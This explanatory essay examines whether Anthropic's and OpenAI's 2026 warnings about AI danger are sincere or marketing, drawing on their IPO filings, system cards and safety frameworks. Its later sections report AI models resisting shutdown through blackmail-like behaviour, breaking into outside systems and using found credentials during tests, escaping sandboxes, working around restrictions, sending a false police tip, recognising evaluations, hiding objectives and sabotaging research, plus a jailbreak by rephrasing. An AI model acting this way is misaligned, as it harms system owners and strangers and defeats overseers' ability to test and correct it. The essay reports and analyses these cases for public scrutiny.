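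On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. It said it was announcing the submission because it expected the news to leak, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). OpenAI added that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. A company can keep its draft confidential while SEC staff review it, but must make the filing public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which it markets the shares. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had told the Associated Press in April that going public means that "people are checking your balance sheet".

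On the day of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the company's plans, with a forecast of how soon AI would do much of its research. They warned that automating everything would be "dangerous" and called for an international body that could slow development. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) calls the essay an implicit investor pitch and doubts that the timing was a coincidence. Unlike a final prospectus, the essay does not expose OpenAI's directors to lawsuits under Section 11.

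## Are warnings of AI danger meant to win sales or favourable rules?

OpenAI published its June 2026 essay on the day it disclosed a draft prospectus, so people suspected it of courting investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had drawn the same suspicion a few days earlier. Most of the argument over why companies warn of danger is about Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more safety-conscious developer.

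### The charges and the replies

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic frightens the government into strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that those rules eliminate startups and open-source models.

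Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, had said much the same in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". He feared that "a small number of companies will control AI", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Anthropic later reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun then repeated his charge, saying companies were using questionable studies to shut out open models, The Decoder reported. LeCun and Sacks both had interests of their own, since Meta gave its models away and Sacks invests in startups for a living.

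Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the charge and claimed common ground with Vice President JD Vance.

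Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, thinks the warnings are advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release publicly because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objected that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing, a key protection, turned off. He also wrote that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He concluded, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played."

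Two months later Anthropic added safeguards and put a Mythos model on sale. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called the routine "scare, hype, release" and traced it to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous. Amodei and Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, helped write that announcement.

A careful company would also follow the sequence Marcus describes, since under a safety framework a developer holds back a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. The GPT-2 example is ambiguous too. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, so it probably wasn't advertising to customers, but it was looking for funding, and Microsoft invested that July.

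Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who previously worked on safety at OpenAI, said Anthropic had given no false-positive rates for Mythos and no comparison with existing security tools. She added that withholding the model stopped experts from checking the claims. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier explained why the false-positive rate mattered. Anthropic had said that contractors reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating 89 percent of the time. But a model that catches nearly every real bug may also report plausible bugs in correct code, and skilled people would then have to sort through thousands of false alarms.

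In May, Anthropic published much of the missing data on false alarms. Mythos had by then flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source software that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6 percent were real. They confirmed only 62.4 percent as high or critical, so the model often overrated the severity of real bugs. The 90.6 percent rate is good and answers the worry about a flood of false alarms fairly well, but it doesn't show how much better Mythos is than older tools or how much attackers gain. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, said in The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) that adversaries had "gotten really good without AI".

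LeCun dismissed the Mythos alarm as "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. This accusation differs from regulatory capture because a company that has deluded itself believes its own warnings, and so is not using them in a sophisticated strategy.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, raises an objection that applies whatever the developers' motives. She told AFP that "the real danger is not in the future" but already "in the present", in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Khlaaf similarly argued that Anthropic's first safety policy focused too much on future catastrophe and too little on ordinary chatbot errors, the AI Now Institute reports. The law gives them some support, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties and very large property damage,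 which would normally exclude all three of Whittaker's harms. But the EU's AI Act covers both hiring software and systemic risk, so lawmakers can address both.

### Two draft prospectuses and two proposals to slow down

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and trains its own successors with little human help. OpenAI followed with its own draft prospectus and essay on 8 June.

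The Anthropic essay reads as both a warning and a sales pitch. Clark and his co-author, Marina Favaro, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems, and that engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They conceded that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. They also wrote that people might lose control of AI systems if the trend led to full self-improvement.

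The paper argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Anthropic expected to do so itself if its leading competitors "also did so in a verifiable manner". That would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to confirm that the others had stopped. The paper acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also argued that a company pausing alone would only change who was in front.

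Anthropic had used similar reasoning in February, when it dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said then that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). So the June proposal did not reverse its position, but it replaced a promise that could bind Anthropic with one that depends on its rivals.

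Lawfare published a more generous reading, in which a market leader had publicly said it was prepared to halt its most lucrative work if competitors verifiably did the same. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think the offer was "a genuine call to slow down" and gave a coordinated slowdown no chance of happening. If he is right about that, Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the offer, whether or not it was sincere. Anthropic's essay did include one promise that outsiders can check, to research and help build the systems needed to verify a pause.

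*OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star, says OpenAI predicted that recursive self-improvement would arrive by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki (2026) made a weaker claim in *Built for broad benefit*, writing that by then "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "may" be done by AI systems working alongside its own researchers. They also listed an automated researcher among the company's three main goals, so the date is as much a target as a warning.

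OpenAI did not invent the date for the share sale. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman had announced in October 2025 that the company aimed for an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal by its own measures and was making "strong progress" toward the second. OpenAI had also asked in 2023 for something similar to the international body that Altman and Pachocki proposed, which could slow development when needed.

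Marcus told AFP that the talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". The ideas were old, so the share sales can at most explain why both companies repeated them in the same week. Anthropic was also reporting new internal data, so the share sales may not explain its timing.

### What each motive would lead a company to do

The three motives would lead a company to behave differently, at least in principle.

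| Main motive | Rules the company would support | What it would do when warnings become costly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Burdening rivals | Rules that are cheap for it and expensive for small or open-source developers | Keep warning while such rules seem achievable |
| Making products sound powerful | Few that bind it, since the publicity is enough | Soften the warnings |
| Real concern | Rules that bind it too, including some expensive ones | Keep warning and accept some losses |

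Anthropic has had a bad year with the US government. Its losses are evidence of sincere warnings only if the warnings caused them.

In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This is good evidence that the company will lose business over a principle. It is only indirect evidence that the company's warnings are sincere, because the dispute was over a contract restriction rather than anything Anthropic had said about human extinction. Still, a company that invents dangers for publicity would probably have given way.

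In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. According to media reports that Roytburg summarises, the controls followed a warning to the White House from Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, whose researchers had got information on software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question. If so, the immediate cause was Amazon's test, though Anthropic's warnings in April may have made officials quicker to act. The order did not cover rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could produce the same information. Anthropic was also on bad terms with the administration by then, so the difference in treatment can't be attributed to the warnings alone.

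Anthropic's response was awkward for its reputation, because the company had called Mythos too dangerous to release and now described the vulnerabilities as minor. The two statements are compatible, since in April Anthropic was describing what Mythos could do at scale, and in June it was describing the results of one way around Fable's safeguards. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic's view. Still, a company that cared mostly about sales would shift its position in the same direction.

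The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argues that Anthropic gained from the ban, because being punished made it look like an underdog and confirmed that its models were powerful. Some customers may well have drawn that conclusion. But Anthropic is unlikely to have sought the ban for publicity, since it lost two flagship products and the government decided on the controls.

Hostility from politicians is the drawback most clearly connected with the warnings. In the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the consequences the company said it might face, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in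 government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic did not promise to change course. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes another passage, in which the company wrote that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" as grounds for closer scrutiny than less open competitors receive.

Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so this passage would be weak evidence by itself. But Sacks's October 2025 post, a direct reply to Clark's essay, confirms part of it from outside the company. Anthropic also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and its court fight over the Pentagon's label, so some of the listed harms had arguably begun, but it is unclear how much of this the warnings caused. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this disappointing by the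 company's standards. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played the danger down in the prospectus, which would be strange if it warned of catastrophe mainly to excite investors.

### What the companies lobbied for

SB 53 is poorly suited to crushing startups because its heavier duties and its fines apply only to large developers, as Amodei noted in his October 2025 reply to Sacks. OpenAI fought the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it. The bill required little new of Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and system cards. Its largest rivals did too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over them.

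The charge of regulatory capture would have fitted California's earlier bill, SB 1047, much better. Developers of open-source models feared that bill most, because it would have held them responsible for models they no longer controlled. A company that wanted to eliminate open-source rivals should have supported it eagerly, but in July 2024 Anthropic asked for a weaker bill, objecting in particular to enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

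New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken or kill strong rules in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany while publicly appearing to support oversight. It also accuses Clark of falsely claiming that the RAISE Act would harm small companies. Clark's claim was doubtful, since the bill targeted only very large developers. But a company that wanted to burden small rivals would have no reason to complain on their behalf. The post criticises Anthropic for wanting too little regulation, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint that it wants too much.

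Sacks has a better case on federal pre-emption, the proposal that national law should override state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress considered in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked the White House for relief from state laws that spring. Dozens of state laws favour companies with large legal departments, and not every state law exempts small firms as SB 53 mostly does. However, Anthropic would also have to comply with all of them, and most large companies in that position ask for one national rule.

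By October 2026 Anthropic was privately promoting a federal bill of its own. According to Lansing, who cites reporting by Politico, it would let the government block a model's release if there was an imminent risk of the model killing more than 50 people. This goes well beyond what Anthropic would accept in 2024. Anthropic's models are among the most capable, so they would be among the first that officials examined. A leading company might also like a rule that keeps competitors from catching up, and the same suspicion applies to a coordinated pause. Lansing concludes that Anthropic does not want regulation taken out of its hands, and the record fits that fairly well. Anthropic has supported rules close to its existing practice and has tried to write the stronger ones itself. Its motive could be self-interest or a sincere belief that it understands the problem better than legislators do.

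### Why motive settles so little

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the company's head of alignment science, who stayed, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of that happening within a decade at over 10 percent. Coxon was not selling Anthropic's products by resigning in protest, so at least some of the fear inside the company is real.

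A sincere warning can also be profitable, so sincerity doesn't rule out the commercial explanations. Someone who fears AI may start a company to build it more carefully, and the company may then attract customers who want a careful supplier and investors who want a powerful product, even if the founders didn't plan this. Companies also grow when their warnings help the business and disappear when their warnings ruin it, so the public will mostly hear from companies whose warnings did little harm to their business.

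Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be worried or only selling. A worried company would issue warnings nine times in ten, and a company that was only selling might do so seven times in ten, because warnings get attention. Hearing a warning should raise the reader's confidence that the company is worried from 50 percent to about 56 percent. Now suppose the company gives up a major customer to keep a safety restriction, which a worried company might do three times in ten and one that was only selling might do once in thirty. That alone would raise the figure from 50 percent to 90 percent. For this reason, the Pentagon dispute is stronger evidence of Anthropic's character than any of its essays, even though the warnings did not cause the dispute.

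Another test of this kind comes from a June 2026 post on Willison's blog, which suggested that a leading laboratory worried about self-improvement should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic was doing the reverse. The test is not entirely fair, since a company that fears misuse has a reason not to give everyone its best model. But Anthropic could have stopped using the model for frontier research without releasing it, and it chose not to. Its stated reason for not pausing alone, that rivals would take the lead, would presumably apply here too.

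Some people in the industry think that warnings are bad for business. Amodei responded to them in August 2026, in remarks that Willison quotes, by denying that warnings by AI leaders were the main reason the public dislikes AI. He blamed a long decline of trust in companies and governments, and rejected the idea of a "glitzy marketing campaign". If the warnings do turn the public against AI, they are poor advertising, at least to consumers, but they may still help sell to the businesses that buy most of Anthropic's products.

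*Against credulous AI hype*, another forum post, recommends treating model announcements and their documentation as advertising aimed at customers and investors. That is a sensible default for capability claims that outsiders can't check. It is less convincing for unflattering disclosures, such as OpenAI's publication of Apollo's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex had become better at sabotaging research, because few companies would choose that as a selling point for business software.

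A company's motive also has no bearing on whether its warning is true, but it matters when the audience has to take the company's word. This is often the case with AI because developers see new models weeks or months before anyone else. The Mythos dispute moved forward when reviewers examined 1,752 reported vulnerabilities, without needing to know why Anthropic had made the announcement. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2028, or a promise to pause if rivals do, so lawmakers and investors have to rely much more on what the company has done at its own expense.

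## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and its own safety reports

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The length is weaker evidence of unusual danger than these comparisons suggest, because Meta went public in 2012, when risk sections were generally shorter, and the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words even though its products could not plausibly cause human extinction.

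Anthropic's prospectus included an unusual warning to investors that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people built or ran it without adequate safeguards. Anthropic said people "both within our organization" and outside it held this concern, in a passage that ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. The company also warned that such systems might do harm at scale without human involvement, because of misalignment, badly specified objectives or "self-preserving behaviors".

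Other warnings concern things that had already happened. Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist shutdown. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also acknowledged that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Companies have good reason to disclose past failures, since investors were able to sue Google's parent for presenting a past event as only a possibility.

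Some of the risks apply only to a company whose models help build their successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Models that misbehave inside the company could therefore spoil that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

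The same document also promotes the company to investors. Anthropic predicted that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started the company largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. Anthropic explained on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and one special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so investors could not push the company towards more caution or less.

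### Warnings that match the safety reports

Most of these warnings have counterparts in documents that customers and regulators could already read. The blackmail warning repeats a result from May 2025, when Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in an invented office scenario, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The closest counterparts to the other warnings are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, and its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.

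| Anthropic to investors, October | Anthropic to customers and regulators, August and September | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons | Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts that a new weapon requires | They agree, and the system card is more precise |
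| Four models entered real outside systems during tests | Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests | They agree |
| Its ability to measure alignment may decline | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | They agree |
| People have got round its safeguards, which are "incomplete" | Anthropic had found no critical-severity way round Fable 5.1's safeguards | Compatible, since the investor warning covers every past failure and the system card only the worst kind in one model |

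Anthropic's assurance that the four models did not try to evade oversight is harder to reconcile with an incident report it published on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in a homicide investigation, an incident that ABC News also mentions in its story on the prospectus. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

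The incident report does not contradict the assurance, which concerned only four models in cybersecurity tests. A model can also work around a restriction in plain view of the people monitoring it. But the phrase "beyond their assigned tasks" is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that breaks into a stranger's server to finish its assigned task has pursued no other goal and has still harmed the server's owner.

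### A "low" risk and an existential one

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after it published the prospectus. In the system card it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as still "low", a judgement that Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Someone who read "low" in the system card and "existential" in the prospectus might suspect that one of the audiences had been given an inaccurate account.

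The ratings and the investor warning have different subjects, however. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained that it rates its current systems, taking into account their capabilities and existing safeguards. The prospectus describes what "sufficiently advanced" AI might do if safeguards were missing. A person can believe that the risk is small this year and large over ten years. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 this year and doubled every year, the chance over ten years would be about 10 percent, with roughly half of it in the final year.

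That explanation works only as long as today's models are clearly different from the dangerous ones, and the gap is closing fast. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recorded observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 by 23 September. Anthropic therefore already had an early version of its next model when it warned investors about future models in its filing a month later.

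The "low" rating also depends heavily on Anthropic being right that its models have no serious hidden misalignment. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that it had failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment did exist, it thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Part of its evidence that nothing serious is hidden comes from tests that a model may recognise as tests.

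This became a practical problem with Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But the model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions a Financial Times report that the institute had not received early access to Mythos 5.1.

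Anthropic told investors about the same weakness when it wrote that its ability to measure alignment might decline, so the "low" rating and the existential warning do not contradict each other. The problem is that "low" has no number attached, so nobody outside the company can say how much worse a model would have to be before the rating changed. Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low" only after its models had broken into other people's systems.

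### What staff said in September

Jacob Coxon resigned in protest seven weeks before the filing. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the odds of extinction above 10 percent. According to the website The State of AI, he also wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called this "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried to draft one for the lawyers.

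The State of AI made a more serious point about timing. For years Anthropic could discuss extinction at little risk, and doing so helped distinguish it from competitors. Errors in its prospectus would cost it more because of the strict liability for that document.

Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" within the organisation, which is true but an odd way to describe the views of the people in charge. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Amodei also warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The passages that journalists quoted from the filing contain no probabilities or dates. An investor who read only those passages would learn that some people at Anthropic were worried, but not that they included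 the chief executive and the head of alignment science.

The prospectus understates the staff's views but doesn't contradict them. Both describe extinction as a real possibility, but they differ on how many people hold that view and how strongly. Securities law gives companies a reason to write this way. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can create liability if the company leaves out facts that undercut the basis investors would assume the opinion has. If Anthropic had printed "10 to 25 percent", a plaintiff could have asked where the figure came from, and nobody has a good method for estimating it, whereas the company could easily prove that "concerns have been raised".

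Anthropic also gave investors a milder version of Hubinger's remark about the missing plan, warning that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It was a little more direct with the general public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five conditions for the company's success, and the first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", which implies that they are not solved yet.

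### Whether the filing is alarming, evasive or merely defensive

Most journalists found the warnings extreme. Mills described them as the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called the disclosures "unusually exhaustive". Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on nearly everything Anthropic publishes, objected instead that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound like a normal company with a grand mission. He also thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

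The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the filing with. It is extraordinary next to Meta's prospectus, or any other company's, but restrained next to what Amodei and Hubinger had said a few weeks earlier. The comparison with Anthropic's own statements is the relevant one for judging whether it describes its technology differently to different audiences, and on that question Mowshowitz has the better case.

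A more cynical view is that risk factors exist to protect the issuer, so readers should not take them as signs of either alarm or calm. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) argues that the warning is there because securities law requires it. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, made a similar point to the Associated Press but praised the transparency that US markets demand.

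Legal protection explains why the warnings exist better than it explains their wording. If Anthropic's lawyers had wanted only protection, the bluntest wording would have worked best, since an investor can hardly complain that a company hid a danger it described in the starkest terms. Instead, Anthropic was specific about past incidents, where the rule on half-truths leaves little choice, and vague about extinction, where it had more freedom. That looks like a compromise between lawyers who wanted the risk disclosed and a company that still had shares to sell. The risk section grew during drafting. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) reports that an early version, which Reuters saw in September, had about 80 pages of risks, although a layout change could account for some of the difference.

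### How close Anthropic is to automating its own research

In its June essay, Anthropic warned the public about recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors in October that its core business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

The two presentations are consistent if Anthropic believes, as it has repeatedly argued, that competitors will automate their research whether or not it does. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that progress could outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models now that AI contributes to its own development. But the essay and the filing differ in emphasis, and each suits its audience.

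Anthropic's safety framework allows a sharper comparison because it sets a threshold for this risk, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company's system cards suggest that the test is roughly whether AI has doubled the pace of development for a sustained period. On 22 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show such an acceleration and that the model was far from able to substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

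On 2 November Anthropic amended the prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found a new sentence in the risk factors, in which the company said its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Meeting it would trigger additional safety requirements. Three days later METR, which had seen a good deal of internal information, published an independent assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz cites its estimate that AI was speeding up research there by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

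On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz disagreed, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". If METR's 1.9 and the framework's factor of two measure the same thing, the estimate was only 0.1 below Anthropic's threshold, and the threshold was well within the estimate's range.

METR's evaluation of the model itself gives Anthropic some support. METR (2026), a summary of that work, rates Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of its results in a contest to train a small language model quickly and cheaply. The evaluators were uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Full automation is a much higher bar than a doubling of speed, so the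 finding doesn't settle whether the company had reached its threshold.

These statements come closest to a real conflict. Within one week, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the definition and told readers of the system card that it had not. "Not yet" and "imminently" are compatible, and Anthropic may have chosen both words honestly. But its incentives would predict this difference. Investors are likely to find an AI that doubles the pace of its own development attractive, even in a list of risks, while crossing the threshold in the safety framework would bring new obligations. Anthropic had also changed this threshold earlier in the year, since it lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes in the August risk report. Because Anthropic sets the threshold, changes it and decides whether it has crossed it, it needs to explain its reasoning more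 fully than a company that leaves those decisions to others.

### The February change and the charge that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company"

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, in September 2023. Many people understood it as a promise to stop training more dangerous models until adequate safeguards existed. According to the Substack essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, one longtime critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", an allusion to Ulysses and the Sirens.

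According to the same essay, the policy never explicitly promised a pause, though one followed from its logic, and Anthropic had reserved the right from the first day to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024 the company replaced some of its numerical limits with more qualitative thresholds, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model without guaranteed safeguards.

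The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. The company describes the policy there as its "voluntary framework", and an appendix now covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53. Changing the voluntary policy therefore probably doesn't breach state law, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still cover what the company says about the policy.

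The February change was an inconsistency over time rather than between audiences. Anthropic made it publicly, eight months before the prospectus, and investors then heard much the same position as everyone else. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic is prepared to host embedded outside evaluators unilaterally, but wants any slowing of frontier development to apply to the whole industry.

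The filing does show how expensive a pause would now be. In the amended version, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing, Rijo reports. Some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, Mills notes. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. A company in that position can still stop a single training run, but a long halt by itself could threaten its survival. The promise Anthropic dropped in February would have been much harder to keep by November, and people who relied on the old policy could learn this more easily from a financial document than from a safety report.

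On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the February change. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and some people who want AI development to go faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped to create it.

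The accusation about self-improvement is largely right, and Anthropic's prospectus supports it. The signers and the company disagree about what follows. A cautious company in the lead may reduce the danger if rivals will build such systems regardless, but Anthropic's participation increases the danger if it speeds everyone up. Neither the prospectus nor the system cards contain evidence that would settle this, because it depends on what OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers would have done without Anthropic. The broader label, "not a safe AI company", also depends partly on this comparison. Anthropic publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than the law requires, but it admits that its safeguards have failed.

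### What the share price cannot show

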